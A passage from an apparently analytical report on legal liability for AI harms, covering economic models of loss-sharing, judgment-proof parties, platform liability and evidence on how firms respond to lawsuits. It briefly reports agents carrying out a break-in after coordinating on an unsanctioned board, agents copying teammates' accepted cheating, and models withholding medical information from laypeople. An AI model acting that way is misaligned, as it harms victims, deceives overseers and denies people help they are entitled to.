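Replacing one agent at a time to see whether the harm disappears doesn't divide the loss in this example. The harm would disappear whichever agent the tester replaced, so all three designs caused it. The Shapley value could divide the loss, but calculating it requires testing every combination of original and replaced agents, and the number of combinations doubles with each agent. Ten agents have 1,024 combinations. If the failure occurs once in 1,000 runs, a tester needs about 3,000 runs of a combination to have a 95% chance of seeing it once, or about three million runs for all the combinations. The developers may have updated their models before the tester finishes.

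Agents also create other agents. Mukherjee and Chang imagine a user who asks for a report on market trends, and an agent that sends out a swarm of smaller ones to copy protected material. The user's general instruction doesn't show that the user copied anything or knew about the copying, and the user could not supervise the swarm. The developer can argue that its product has many lawful uses. Mukherjee and Chang propose that courts draw a graph of how each person, company and system influenced the others. Courts would then examine each system's goals, ability to predict consequences and safeguards as evidence of the human choices behind it. In the refrigerator case, a graph would show who influenced whom, but the judge would still have to decide how much each connection counts.

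The Hugging Face break-in shows that responsibility is much easier to assign when one company runs all the agents. Davis Wright Tremaine (2026) cites an investigation that found more than 1,200 agents exchanging over 70,000 messages and files on an unsanctioned message board. About 700 of them carried out the attack. Nobody needs to know which of the 700 got in first, because OpenAI ran them all. If they had belonged to 20 companies, each company could have said that its agents had only read the messages.

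Experiments offer only a little help with mixed groups. In Vaid's tests, agents cheated more after they had seen a teammate's cheat accepted, and Shapira and colleagues also saw unsafe practices spread from one agent to another. But each of the two chat servers in the Shapira study ran agents on a single company's model, so the study can't show how agents from different developers affect each other.

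American courts have a rule for victims who can't say which of several wrongdoers hurt them. In *Summers v. Tice* (1948), two hunters carelessly fired in the same direction, and one pellet hit a man in the eye. California's Supreme Court made each hunter liable unless he could prove that the shot was not his. The rule applies only when all the defendants were careless, and in the refrigerator example perhaps nobody was, since each agent had passed its own tests. A shop owner might have a stronger claim against the company that ran the marketplace where the agents interacted. That company could have capped repeated orders and kept one log of all the messages, which none of the three developers could do alone.

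## What each rule does to the incentive to invest in safety

In the refrigerator example, the marketplace could have capped repeated orders, but it had little financial reason to do so if the shop bore the whole loss. Economists judge liability rules largely by whether they lead people to take precautions worth their cost. Brown (1973), in *Toward an Economic Theory of Liability*, modeled the problem mathematically. Shavell (1980), in *Strict Liability versus Negligence*, compared the two main rules and considered how much of a risky activity people engage in.

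### The cost of an accident and the cost of avoiding it

Suppose a developer spends x on precautions and a user spends y. Together they determine p(x, y), the chance of an accident that does a stranger harm worth H. Society wants the smallest total of precautions and expected harm:

x + y + p(x, y)H

A developer that must pay a share s of the loss considers only its own costs, so it minimises

x + s · p(x, y)H

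The user pays the rest of the loss and minimises y + (1 − s) · p(x, y)H.

For society, another dollar of precaution is worthwhile as long as it prevents more than a dollar of expected harm. A developer that bears half the loss stops spending sooner, once another dollar would prevent less than two dollars of expected harm. The user, who bears the other half, also stops too soon. Since the two shares add up to the whole loss, a court that strengthens one party's incentive by changing the split weakens the other's.

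In an invented example, an AI agent sends payment reminders for small firms and sometimes accuses a stranger who owes nothing, which does $1,000 of harm. The chance of this happening is 5% per firm per year. For $15 per firm, the developer can add a safeguard that checks each reminder against the firm's accounts and cuts the chance to 1%. The firm's owner can also review the reminders before they go out, which takes $10 worth of time and halves the chance, with or without the safeguard.

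| Precautions | Their cost | Chance of harm | Expected harm | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | $0 | 5% | $50 | $50 |
| Developer's safeguard | $15 | 1% | $10 | $25 |
| Owner's review | $10 | 2.5% | $25 | $35 |
| Both | $25 | 0.5% | $5 | $30 |

The best outcome is the safeguard alone. Whether the parties reach it depends on s. If the owner doesn't review, the safeguard prevents $40 of expected harm and saves the developer 40s, so the developer buys it once s exceeds 0.375. If there is no safeguard, review prevents $25 of expected harm and saves the owner 25(1 − s), which exceeds the $10 of time it takes as long as s is below 0.6. With the safeguard in place, review prevents only $5 of expected harm, so the owner doesn't review.

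Therefore, only the owner takes care if the developer's share is below 0.375, and only the developer does if it is above 0.6. Between those values, either outcome can persist, because each party has a reason to do nothing if the other is taking care. So an even split may lead to the worse outcome, where only the owner takes care and the total cost is $35 instead of $25. This is more likely if the developer decides first and owners can see that the safeguard is missing, because the developer pays $20 if it installs the safeguard and only $12.50 if it leaves the owner to take care.

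A negligence rule can avoid this. If the developer owes the whole loss unless it installed the safeguard, it will spend $15 to avoid an expected liability of $25 if the owner reviews, or $50 if the owner doesn't. The rule also works when both precautions are worthwhile. If review cost only $3, the best outcome would be to have both, at a total cost of $23. No split of the loss would produce that outcome, because the owner would add review to the safeguard only if the developer's share, s, were below 0.4, and the developer would add the safeguard to review only if s were above 0.75. But if a developer that installs the safeguard owes nothing and the owner owes whatever loss remains, both have enough reason to take their precautions.

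Negligence has two weaknesses. First, a court has to know whether the safeguard was worth its cost, which is difficult when the technology changes every few months. Second, a careful developer doesn't pay for the $10 of expected harm that remains. If nobody else pays for it either, an owner who values the agent at $20 will buy it for $15, although each sale costs society $25. Shavell argues for strict liability on this ground, because the price then includes the remaining harm and people stop using products that are worth less to them than their full cost.

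Courts can't set s as precisely as the model assumes, and jurors may not assign blame where a lawyer would expect. *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?* (Nguyen, Xu and colleagues, 2026) asked 199 American mock jurors to divide the fault in scenarios such as a fake kidnapping and a loss of data. About 36% gave some of it to the AI system itself. The jurors then learned that an AI system can't legally be at fault. In 27% to 73% of the cases where they had blamed the AI, depending on the measure, some of that blame moved to the user or the victim instead of the company that deployed the system.

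Such a shift could matter a great deal near a threshold. If jurors in the reminder example lowered the developer's share from 0.65 to 0.55, the developer could drop the safeguard and rely on owners to review. However, the study tested blame after an accident, not whether companies anticipate that blame.

### The least-cost avoider

Legal economists call the party that can prevent harm at the lowest total cost the *least-cost avoider*, an idea they owe mainly to the legal scholar Guido Calabresi. The total includes both the precaution and any harm that still occurs. In the example, the developer is the least-cost avoider because its safeguard, though $5 more expensive than review, leaves much less harm.

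Whether the developer or the user can more easily prevent a harm depends on the harm. If an agent might delete a firm's only copy of its records, the firm knows that no other copy exists and can make one for a few dollars, while the developer would have to ask every customer whether they had a backup. The developer is better placed to prevent a model from reproducing memorised lyrics, because users can't remove duplicates from the training data.

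The appropriate liability rule can also depend on the profession. In *Enterprise Liability for (Some) AI*, Logue would replace lawsuits over some AI harms with a compensation scheme modelled on workers' compensation, but would keep existing duties for financial and legal advice, since the developer or adviser may well be the cheapest cost avoider for careless advice.

Looking for a single least-cost avoider is risky when several parties control different things. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) warns that any party with no exposure to liability will underinvest in safety. In its example, a human supervisor is liable for approving the last step, but the designer of the faulty memory or document search that caused the error is not. That arrangement would make the supervisor approve more carefully but leave the fault in place.

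### When the user cannot pay

So far we have assumed that the owner could pay whatever a court ordered. Shavell (1986), in *The Judgment Proof Problem*, analysed what happens when the person liable cannot. Someone with $30,000 treats a liability of $100,000 like one of $30,000, since they lose everything either way. They therefore take too little care and engage too readily in risky activities.

Suppose the firm in the example has only $100 and is the only party liable. Review would cut its expected payment from $5 to $2.50. The owner won't spend time worth $10 to save $2.50, and the developer, which owes nothing, won't install the safeguard. Neither takes care, so the total cost is $50.

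If the developer owes the remaining $900, its expected payment is $45 without the safeguard and $9 with it. The safeguard costs the developer $15 and saves it $36, so the developer installs it and the total cost falls to $25.

Shavell also showed that this problem is smaller under negligence than under strict liability, because taking care removes the whole liability instead of only making it less likely. In the example, a strictly liable owner reviews the reminders only if the firm has more than $400. Under negligence, $200 is enough, though an owner whose firm has $100 still won't review them.

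Compulsory insurance is another remedy, but its effect depends on what the insurer can observe. An insurer can verify that a firm has set a spending cap and offer a discount for it, but it can hardly tell whether the owner reads the reminders, and an insured owner has even less reason to read them. Lawmakers could instead require a minimum level of assets. Shavell (2005), in *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance*, warns that this may exclude some parties with few assets from an activity they ought to be allowed to engage in. For AI, these could include a student with a useful agent and no savings.

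Residual liability works only if somebody in the chain can pay, and developers can be judgment-proof too. *Spreading the Risk of Scalable Legal Services* (2026) notes that the companies offering AI legal services are often young and have little money. If the developer in the example could pay only $300 of the $900, the safeguard would save it $12, less than the $15 it costs, and the developer would no longer invest in it.

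Perhaps nobody would answer for a catastrophe caused by an AI system. In *Product Safety in the Age of AI*, Chen and Hua study products such as self-driving cars that might cause social harm too large for full liability to be practical, as well as ordinary accidents. They find that making companies pay more than the actual harm in ordinary accidents can reduce excessive autonomy and leave society better off, even if it reduces research. Noema's *Your AI Breaks It You Buy It* similarly proposes punitive damages when an AI system does modest harm that could easily have been a disaster. The aim is sensible, but a jury would have to estimate the chance of a disaster that didn't happen, and experts' estimates of such chances differ by large factors.

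### Making the developer pay the shortfall

*Manufacturer Liability for Harms Caused by Consumers to Others* (Hay and Spier, 2005) provides the formal basis for residual liability. It asks whether a manufacturer should pay when its customer hurts somebody else. Hay and Spier had guns, cars and lawnmowers in mind, but the same question applies to AI developers.

If owners bear the whole loss and can pay for it, competing developers will supply the safeguard. Such an owner expects to spend $35 with the plain agent, counting the time for review, and only $10 with the safeguarded one, so the owner will pay up to $25 extra for a safeguard that costs $15. In the earlier result, an owner who bore most of the loss ended up reviewing. The result differs here because the owner can now see the safeguard and buy it.

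A customer with $100 in assets would pay only $4 extra for the safeguard, so nobody would sell it. Hay and Spier show that the best strict liability rule in this case makes the customer pay first, as far as their assets allow, and the manufacturer pay the rest. Customers still have some reason to be careful. The manufacturer designs a safer product, and the product's price rises to include the expected harm, so people buy the right amount.

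This result depends on four conditions:

- Manufacturers compete, so prices reflect costs.
- Buyers can see how safe a product is before they buy it.
- Manufacturers can pay the damages.
- Customers are alike in their wealth and in their tendency to cause harm.

The fourth fails most obviously for a general-purpose chatbot, which serves both retired teachers and fraudsters. Hay and Spier give a numerical example. A product costs $10 to make. Of its buyers, 99% do no harm and value it at $12.99, while the other 1% each cause $300 of harm and value it at $310.01. If only customers are liable but have no money, the price is $10 and everyone buys. If the manufacturer is liable, it must add the average harm of $3, which raises the price to $13. That is one cent more than the product is worth to the harmless customers, so they stop buying. Only the harmful ones remain, and the price rises to $310.

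For every 100 potential customers, a benefit of about $296 shrinks to one cent. The example is extreme, and it assumes that neither side can take precautions. Unlike the manufacturer in the example, a hosted AI service can charge different customers different prices, ask for identification before it unlocks a risky feature, and close accounts. These abilities make residual liability more attractive for a hosted chatbot than for a lawnmower, but they don't exist for a downloaded model.

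Residual liability also distorts investment in safety when customers differ in wealth. Solvent customers already expect to pay for the harm they cause, so they avoid products whose price also covers harm caused by insolvent customers. Manufacturers attract them by making products safer than necessary. Hay and Spier conclude that residual liability is still better if enough customers are insolvent. This makes the case for it stronger for consumer chatbots, where few users could pay damages for a death, than for software sold to banks.

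Joint and several liability has much the same effect as residual liability, because the developer pays the stranger and can recover from the user only what the user has. A model bill for American states from the Future of Life Institute (2026), which campaigns on the risks of AI, would authorise joint and several liability along the whole supply chain. It would also treat developers of the most advanced models as manufacturers, unless somebody else had substantially altered the model. Nguyen and colleagues suggest limiting joint and several liability to those who deploy or use generative AI without reasonable care.

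### Screening the customers

Later work has examined companies that can check whom they serve. *Holding Platforms Liable* (Hua and Spier, 2024) models a platform that connects users with outside firms, some of which are harmful. If the harmful firms can pay in full for the harm they cause, holding them liable keeps them away, and the platform does not need to be liable. If they can't, making the platform pay the shortfall leads it to raise its price, which drives out the harmful firms if they are the ones least willing to pay. If the higher price doesn't drive them out, the platform spends more on finding and blocking them.

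Hua and Spier find that the best amount of platform liability may still be less than the full shortfall. A platform pays for the harm but doesn't receive all the benefits that firms get from using it, so heavy liability can make it screen too much. An AI company that hosts other people's agents might likewise reject a small clinic's agent because checking it costs more than the clinic's fee.

According to Zennyo (2023), in *Should Platforms be Held Liable for Defective Third-Party Goods?*, sellers invest less in safety when their platform takes on liability, and consumers may gain or lose overall. Consumers gain more if the platform responds by screening out sellers who couldn't pay.

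### When nobody can see the developer's effort

Buyers can see whether a gun has a lock, but not how thoroughly a developer tested its AI model. *Mitigating Generative AI Hallucinations* (De Chiara, Manna and Singh, 2025) models a professional, such as a doctor or engineer, who may consult an AI system before making a risky decision. The professional can pay to check the AI's advice, and the developer can invest in accuracy, but that investment is hidden.

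If the professional is liable, they check the AI's advice and choose whether to take the risk exactly as society would want. But the developer invests nothing extra in safety, because customers can't see the investment and won't pay for it. If the developer is liable, it invests, but the professional has less reason to check. De Chiara and colleagues conclude that the professional should be liable only if checking is critical, and that the developer should be liable once the technology becomes accurate enough to use without checking.

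They also find that a better model can make things worse, as the reminder example can illustrate. Suppose the developer and owner split the loss evenly. The developer has left out the safeguard but the owner reviews, so the chance of harm is 2.5%. The model then improves at no cost, and the chance of harm without any precautions falls from 5% to 3.9%. Review would now save the owner $9.75, just less than the $10 it costs, so the owner stops. The safeguard would save the developer $14.50, just less than the $15 it costs, so the developer still leaves it out. The chance of harm rises from 2.5% to 3.9%, and the total cost rises from $35 to $39.

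The owner in this example at least knows the error rate. *Advisory algorithms, automation bias and liability rules* (Obidzinski and Oytana, 2025) considers users who think an algorithm is more accurate than it is. It finds that making the user fully liable is best when users don't have this bias. When they do, giving the manufacturer a larger share of the liability can help, partly because the manufacturer then profits less from the user's mistake. This shift may even lead the user to put in more effort. The finding supports treating consumers who overtrust a chatbot differently from professionals who have measured its errors.

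### What the legal tests encourage

Each test from the earlier cases affects the incentive to invest in safety, although none was framed in those terms. The Munich test makes the developer responsible for what simple prompts produce, so the developer can save money by removing duplicates from its data, buying licences or filtering answers. It also gives the user a reason not to provoke the system. The developer's incentive weakens at the point where responsibility passes to the user. If that happens after a few hundred altered requests, the developer gains nothing on the output claim by making its refusals ten times stronger or by removing the text from the model, so a refusal that costs little to build may be enough. The separate claim over the copy inside the model partly corrects this, because refusals don't remove that copy.

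If an American court treated the user as the one who made the copy, the developer would usually bear almost no responsibility for outputs. Only the user would then have a reason to take care, and the user often wants the copy.

Section 230 makes it safe for websites to screen posts but gives them no financial reason to do so. Its immunity also favors passive services, because under the material contribution test, a company that adds words to other people's content risks liability that a company that only copies it doesn't. That risk is useful when it stops an AI from inventing a "proven system" for getting rich. But it may also discourage features that explain a confusing post or warn about a suspicious one, because a mistake in the warning would be the company's own statement.

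European hosts have a strong reason to respond to complaints but a weaker one to search for illegal content themselves, since whatever they find counts as knowledge and obliges them to act. The Digital Services Act reduces this disincentive by providing that a voluntary search doesn't by itself end a host's exemption from liability.

A test of intent may discourage developers from investigating how their systems are used to infringe. If a claimant must prove that the developer knew of the infringement, an internal study of how users extract novels not only costs money but may later become evidence. *Cox* reduced this risk by making knowledge alone insufficient for liability, but it also gave developers less reason to act on what they learn. A developer that discovers a common trick for extracting books can leave it unfixed, because it bears none of the loss unless it encourages infringement.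 The test does give developers a strong reason to watch their advertising, which costs little but may prevent very little copying.

The defect test comes closest to the calculation in the model. A safeguard that costs $15 and prevents $40 of harm is a reasonable alternative design, so a developer that leaves it out risks paying for the whole loss. Lawfare similarly describes the purpose of American product liability as getting companies to test products and add worthwhile precautions before launch. The developer also has a reason to compare designs and record why it chose one, especially in places like California, where it must justify its design.

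A company's design records can be used against it in court if they show that it compared two designs and chose the worse one to save money, so some lawyers will advise engineers to write less down. A court can counteract this by treating a company that never tested an alternative no better than one that tested it and rejected it without a good reason.

The defect test may also lead developers to spend more on precautions whose effect is easy to prove in court, such as interrupting a chat when the user is in crisis, and less on better training data. A developer that mainly wants to win lawsuits will therefore spend too much on filters and too little on the model itself.

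### Whether deployers can pass the pressure on

If only deployers are liable, they will set spending caps and supervise their systems, because those are within their control. Liability then affects developers only through the market. For this to work, a hotel that expects to pay for its chatbot's mistakes must be able to find out which model makes fewer of them, and then switch to it or demand better terms. Gray Swan's comparisons of cheating rates help with the first step, but they cover cheating at programming, which is irrelevant to most hotels.

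Bargaining is harder because, as Hyperdimensional's *How Should AI Liability Work? (Part II)* points out, companies usually sell software as is and disclaim all liability in long contracts. A large bank can negotiate an exception, but a 20-room hotel accepts the standard terms, and switching developers doesn't help if they all offer the same ones.

Even without disclaimers, developers may invest too little in safety. In *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*, Tsoy (2026) models a developer that sells competing firms access to its AI model. The firms could be travel agencies, for example, whose chatbots might give bad legal advice about cancellations. They bear the cost of accidents, and they can train the model further on their own data or pay the developer to make it safer for everyone.

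Competition generally leads the agencies to spend more on safety than would maximise the industry's profits. The developer may spend too little, even though the agencies know what they are buying, because the fees it negotiates don't reflect the full benefit of its work. Tsoy considers lower-impact errors, not catastrophes, that more training data can reduce, so the results apply better to a chatbot that misstates a refund policy than to an agent that breaks into another company.

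Rules that apply only to deployers can reduce safety. *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari, 2025) studies minimum safety standards, which work differently from liability but put pressure on the same companies. In its model, a developer builds a general system and a specialist firm adapts it.

To use invented numbers, suppose the developer and the specialist would each add one unit of safety without any rule, for a total of 2. A regulator then requires the specialist to deliver at least 1.9 units. The developer can then stop contributing, because the specialist must reach 1.9 regardless. If the specialist still makes a small profit, it provides all the safety itself, and the total falls from 2 to 1.9. Laufer and colleagues find that suitable standards for both companies avoid this and can leave both better off.

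Tsoy doesn't find this effect in a model with more detailed assumptions about competition, bargaining and the cost of training. In that model, minimum standards raise safety whether they apply to the developer or the deployer, although strict ones reduce profits and may slow adoption. It is therefore uncertain how often weak rules backfire. Both models still give a reason not to rely on deployers alone, because the developer can leave safety work to them or fail to capture the full value of the safety work it does itself.

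American law has begun to reflect this for one type of harm. Nguyen and colleagues report that Colorado's 2026 law divides responsibility between developers and deployers according to their relative fault when a covered automated system contributes to unlawful discrimination. In the model's terms, s is then set case by case, so a developer can't predict its share or assume it will be zero.

### What more liability costs

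Suppose, unlike before, that the safeguard sometimes stops useful reminders and that each owner loses $12 as a result. The safeguard's true cost is then $27 and its total $37, which makes it worse than review at $35. A developer that bears the whole loss would still install it, because most of the $12 falls on its customers. It would stop only if enough of them cancelled their subscriptions. This is the same excessive screening that Hua and Spier describe, except that it blocks useful answers rather than useful firms.

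Medical questions are a serious example. In *Defensive AI*, Gringras reports that most leading models hedge when a layperson describes symptoms but give the full clinical picture when a doctor describes the same ones. The layperson may have no doctor to ask. Gringras argues that a company could also be liable if its system recognises a life-threatening condition and withholds the finding. If courts accepted this, the developer would be liable for some of the harm caused by refusing too much, which would better balance its incentives. But such a claim is hard to bring, because the user may never learn what the chatbot left out.

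A developer can also withdraw a feature. Suppose the developer earns $20 from advertising for each firm that uses the reminder agent, and each firm gets $60 of value from it. With the safeguard, precautions and harm cost a total of $25 per firm. The agent is worth having, but a developer that bears the full $25 loses $5 on each firm and closes it down. If the developer could charge the firms, it would keep the agent running. Strict liability is therefore more likely to eliminate free services that people value than paid ones.

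Liability can change what a system records. *Optimal Medical Liability for AI* (Chan, 2026) considers an AI system that acts as the doctor. A patient who gets worse may have received bad advice, ignored good advice or simply had a disease that progressed. If the records distinguish these causes, a court can make the developer pay for its own errors. If they don't, any payment that penalizes the developer for bad advice also protects the patient from the consequences of ignoring the advice. Because the developer designs the records, it may keep fewer of them if it expects them to hurt it in court more often than they help. It may cite its users' privacy, which is sometimes a good reason.

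Yao's preferred rule, which counts missing records against whoever controlled the logging, makes this strategy less attractive. The rule works best if the law also specifies what a company must record, because otherwise a court may not realise that anything is missing.

Users can become careless when someone else pays. Carelessness does no damage in the reminder example, since review isn't worthwhile once the safeguard exists. But it could be disastrous when an agent has access to a firm's only records, because no safeguard replaces a backup. This is a reason to make the user pay first, as Hay and Spier propose, even if the user can pay only a little. A user who stands to lose $100 will still make a backup that costs a few dollars if the loss is likely enough.

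Residual liability is hardest on developers that publish their models' weights. In the example, a developer with the safeguard still expects to pay $9 for each firm with assets of $100. A hosted service can add that to its price, but a developer that gives its model away can't, and a million such firms would cost it $9 million. If they all switched the safeguard off, the expected cost would be $45 million and the developer couldn't close their accounts, so it would probably not publish the weights.

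Withholding a model's weights would be the right decision if the harm outweighed the benefits. But many benefits of open weights go to researchers, small firms and people who want to keep their data on their own computers, not to the developer, so the developer will withhold some models that are worth publishing. Excusing the developer whenever someone has altered the model, as the Future of Life Institute's bill would do for substantial alterations, solves this but brings back the previous problem, because whoever altered the model may be anonymous or have no money.

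*Staged Access and Liability for Dual-Use Artificial Intelligence* (Gans, 2026) studies models that can help both attackers and defenders. The developer can first give access to a limited group, so that defenders can prepare while attackers are shut out. In the main case Gans considers, full liability is best if this period is long enough. If delay is expensive, a shorter period with partial liability can be better. Depending on the costs, it may be best to withhold the model, release it in stages or release it at once. The release date matters more for open weights than for a hosted service, because a developer that publishes too early can't take the copies back.

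## Evidence on how firms and insurers respond to liability

No published study has yet isolated the effect of liability on AI companies' safety spending, so the models' predictions remain untested for AI. Economists have better data on other industries, where the law sometimes changed for one group of products but not for similar ones. The effects they find on safety and on innovation are not always in the same direction.

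### Small aircraft after 1994

American makers of small aircraft used to face lawsuits over planes they had built decades earlier. In 1994, Congress barred most product liability claims against the manufacturer once a plane was 18 years old. In *Product Liability and Moral Hazard*, Helland and Tabarrok (2008) used this cut-off to test for moral hazard, the tendency to take less care when someone else will bear the loss.

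Helland and Tabarrok drew 20,000 aircraft from more than 210,000 on the American register and followed them from 1982 to 2003. When owners lost the right to sue the manufacturer, a plane's chance of an accident in a given year fell by about 11%, from 0.74% to 0.66%. The published version puts the fall at 13.6%, according to Marginal Revolution's *Aviation, Liability Law, and Moral Hazard* (2013). Owners also retired some planes sooner and flew much less at night, when crashes are more often fatal, though the data on flying hours cover only two years after the law changed. Helland and Tabarrok found no fall in accidents when they repeated the analysis as if Congress had changed the law in 1987, so planes don't simply become safer when they turn 18 years old.

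A manufacturer can't redesign a plane that left the factory 18 years ago, so the study measures only how owners and pilots responded. It is therefore a better guide to downloaded models, which the developer can't recall, than to hosted chatbots, which the developer can still change. Pilots also have an unusually strong reason to be careful because they risk their own lives, unlike a user whose agent defames a stranger. Helland and Tabarrok note that consumers of many products have few effective ways to prevent accidents, so moral hazard matters little for those products. Someone who chats with a companion bot is probably closer to those consumers than to a pilot.

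Liability can also make a product less safe by keeping old versions in use. In *Strict Product Liability and Safety*, Nelson and Drews (2008) studied the effects of an earlier rise in liability for aircraft manufacturers. The manufacturers' liability expenses rose by 775% between 1976 and 1986, sales of new planes fell by 90%, and the fleet grew older. Nelson and Drews estimate that this ageing raised the accident rate by 25% to 35% between 1981 and 2000. Recessions in the early 1980s also hurt sales, so liability may not be the only cause. AI companies replace models far more quickly than pilots replace planes, but liability could still keep a less safe model in use if it delayed a safer one. In Gray Swan's tests, for example, Google's newer Gemini 4 Neon cheated much less than Gemini 3.8 Flash.

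### Research budgets and medical implants

When Galasso and Luo wrote *When does product liability risk chill innovation?* (2019), they knew of only two earlier statistical studies of liability and innovation, one of them their own. In the other, Viscusi and Moore (1993) compared large American firms in the 1980s and found that those with higher liability insurance costs spent more on research and development. At the average level of liability costs, the increase in research spending relative to firm size was 15%, but at very high levels the effect turned negative.

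This is the pattern we would expect if moderate liability makes companies look for safer designs. But Viscusi and Moore compared different firms at one point in time, and an inventive firm may pay more for insurance because its products are new and untested, so research spending could explain the liability costs rather than the reverse. Galasso and Luo's earlier study partly avoids this problem by following changes in state law. When states reduced doctors' exposure to malpractice claims, patenting of medical devices fell, perhaps because doctors had less need of devices that reduce the risk of injury.

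The implant study found a large effect in the opposite direction. Vitek, the leading maker of jaw implants, went bankrupt in 1990 after its products failed. Patients then sued DuPont, which had supplied a polymer for the implants and had far more money. Around the same time, patients with silicone breast implants sued the silicone suppliers. Other materials suppliers feared similar lawsuits, and many stopped selling to implant makers of any kind.

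Galasso and Luo compared American patents for implants with patents for other medical devices between 1985 and 1995. They left out jaw and breast implants so that the failure of those products would not distort the result. After 1990, implant patents fell by 36% relative to the other devices. They also found a fall when they used foreign firms as the benchmark, chosen because these firms could more easily buy from suppliers outside the United States. Patenting of the polymers used in implants did not fall, even at DuPont, because implants were a small part of the suppliers' business.

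In 1998, Congress exempted suppliers from liability if they took no part in designing or making the implants. Implant patenting began a gradual recovery four or five years later. Galasso and Luo estimated that the lost devices cost at least $4.1 billion a year, but they did not subtract the benefit of having fewer faulty devices.

They name AI as an industry where the same thing could happen, because a few large suppliers serve many small startups that might go bankrupt. A company that sells access to a general-purpose model earns little from any one companion app. If one teenager's death could cost it more than it earns from all such apps, it may refuse to serve them. Whether that would be good or bad depends on whether the apps are mostly harmless, which a count of patents can't show. The study gives some support to the line Judge Conway drew in *Garcia* between supplying general technology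 and helping to build the product.

A later study, Galasso and Luo's *Product Liability Litigation and Innovation*, tracked lawsuits against leading medical device companies. After a lawsuit, the sued company and its competitors in the same category introduced fewer new products, but their patenting, a sign of research activity, did not slow. If AI developers behave similarly, lawsuits over companion chatbots would delay new ones without reducing research in general.

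### What AI companies changed

The evidence on AI consists only of sequences of events, so a change that follows a lawsuit may have another cause. The table lists the clearest examples.

| Change | What came before it | Likelier cause |
|---|---|---|
| Character.AI announces a separate model for teenagers, December 2024 | A second family lawsuit, days earlier | Litigation |
| Suno rejects well-known lyrics, by February 2025 | GEMA's lawsuit, January 2025 | Litigation |
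| OpenAI introduces parental controls, September 2025 | The Raine lawsuit and wide press coverage, August 2025 | Litigation and publicity together |
| Character.AI ends open-ended chats for minors, November 2025 | Lawsuits, a federal inquiry, a Californian law and a Senate bill | Regulation, with litigation behind it |
| X stops Grok from undressing real people in photographs, January 2026 | A British investigation and blocks in two Asian countries | Regulation and publicity |
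| Meta agrees to change Facebook and Instagram, August 2026 | Lawsuits by state attorneys general | Litigation by governments |

Character.AI's restriction on minors was the most drastic of these. Fortune (2025) reported that the company announced it on 29 October 2025 and set a deadline of 25 November. In the meantime it limited minors to two hours of chat a day and introduced age checks. According to the attorneys general's count, reported in *Bankrupt Chatbot Startup Looking to Sell Troves of Child Data* (Harrison Dupré, 2026), minors held 2.1 million of the company's 21 million American accounts, so the ban affected about a tenth of them.

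Bloomberg Government's *Character.AI to Ban Children From Talking to Its Chatbots* (2025) attributed the ban to both lawmakers and lawsuits, while the company cited regulators, safety experts and parents. The timing suggests that regulation mattered more, because two senators had proposed banning AI companions for minors the day before the announcement, whereas the court had let Garcia's case proceed five months before it. But the lawsuits had done much to bring the issue to the senators' attention, so litigation may have been an indirect cause even if Character.AI acted because of the bill.

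OpenAI moved faster after Adam Raine's parents sued it on 26 August 2025. That day it acknowledged that its safeguards could weaken in long conversations and said it would soon offer parental controls, which it released on 29 September. The Federal Trade Commission questioned OpenAI and other chatbot companies on 11 September, between the promise and the release. In October, OpenAI reported that an update developed with more than 170 clinicians had cut inadequate answers in mental health conversations by 65% to 80%. This is the company's own measurement, and it doesn't show how much of the work was under way before the lawsuit. The lawsuit and the newspaper stories appeared on the same day, so nobody can separate fear of damages from fear of bad publicity as motives for OpenAI's changes.

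The Munich and London judgments are harder to connect with any change. Suno and Stability AI began blocking prompts after they were sued but long before a judge ruled. A defendant has good reason to act early, since each new infringing output can add to the damages, and Stability's block also led Getty to drop a claim. Entering GEMA's prompts into the same model before and after the November 2025 judgment could have shown whether ChatGPT gave out lyrics less often afterward.

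Google announced an appeal against the Munich ruling on AI Overviews. It had already corrected the false answer about the publisher, but this did not require changing how it handles complaints. It also declined to act on a complaint from the doctor in the Aachen case. That complaint probably came after the Munich ruling, because German courts usually grant interim injunctions only to people who apply within a month or two. If so, one adverse ruling was not enough to make Google's staff take such complaints seriously.

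Litigation is most clearly linked to product changes when a settlement requires them. AEI's *Meta’s Multistate Settlement over Alleged Harm to Minors and Deception* (2026) describes two agreements that require Meta to make many changes to its apps and could cost it about $18 billion. Even then, a promise to change a feature doesn't prove that teenagers are safer afterwards.

### A developer that ran out of money

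Character Technologies filed for bankruptcy on 12 October 2026. In a filing quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Files for Chapter 11 in Delaware* (2026), the company said that its high costs, "coupled with potential litigation related liabilities and regulatory engagement," had contributed to its inability to support the business.

Liability was probably not the main cause of Character.AI's bankruptcy. Koebler (2026), in *Character.ai's Bankruptcy Documents Show the Economics of AI Don't Work*, reports that the company called its legal costs enormous but said its business was unsustainable even without them. Law360's *Character.AI Files Ch. 11 With $20M Sale Bid From Disney* likewise emphasises development costs and puts the debts at more than $50 million. A bankrupt company has a reason to blame outside events, so its admission about the business is more credible than its complaint about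 lawsuits.

The auction shows how the judgment-proof problem can continue after a bankruptcy. According to *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026), Smirks and Pangs Acquisition won the app, the brand and the AI models with a bid of over $32 million. Disney won a licence to some of the intellectual property, along with certain legal claims, for $20 million. Harrison Dupré reports that the investment firm behind Smirks and Pangs had incorporated it only on 13 November. Buyers in such sales usually take the assets free of most earlier claims. If the new company owns little besides the app, its backers risk roughly what they paid, however much harm the chatbot does later. Such a company could pay a few awards the size of K.G.M.'s $6 million, but not a few dozen.

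Financially healthy companies reveal less about how they respond to liability. Microsoft's annual reports have warned for years that problems with AI could lead to legal liability, but such warnings mainly protect a company against later claims by investors that it hid the risk. They rarely include estimates of the losses or the spending meant to prevent them.

*Behind the Curtain*, an Axios column by VandeHei and Allen (2026), describes cases over chatbots, copyright and agents that are heading for juries, and notes that Anthropic paid $1.5 billion to settle with authors and publishers. VandeHei and Allen expect companies' lawyers to press for less candour about danger, because a public warning helps a claimant prove that the harm was foreseeable. This is a forecast, but it fits the incentive to keep fewer records. Under securities law, however, investors can sue a company for concealing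 a risk, so candour may last longer in filings than in research papers.

### What insurers exclude and what they test

Most businesses that use AI rely on general liability insurance, which pays when a customer is injured or a competitor sues over an advertisement. Since January 2026, American insurers have been able to add exclusions for generative AI to these policies, using standard wording drafted by the company Verisk. One version excludes bodily injury, property damage, and "personal and advertising injury", which includes defamation. A narrower version excludes only personal and advertising injury. The exclusions are optional, so a business has to read its own policy to know whether it is covered. The insurer W. R. Berkley drafted a much broader exclusion for other policies, including those that protect directors. It applies to almost any use of AI.

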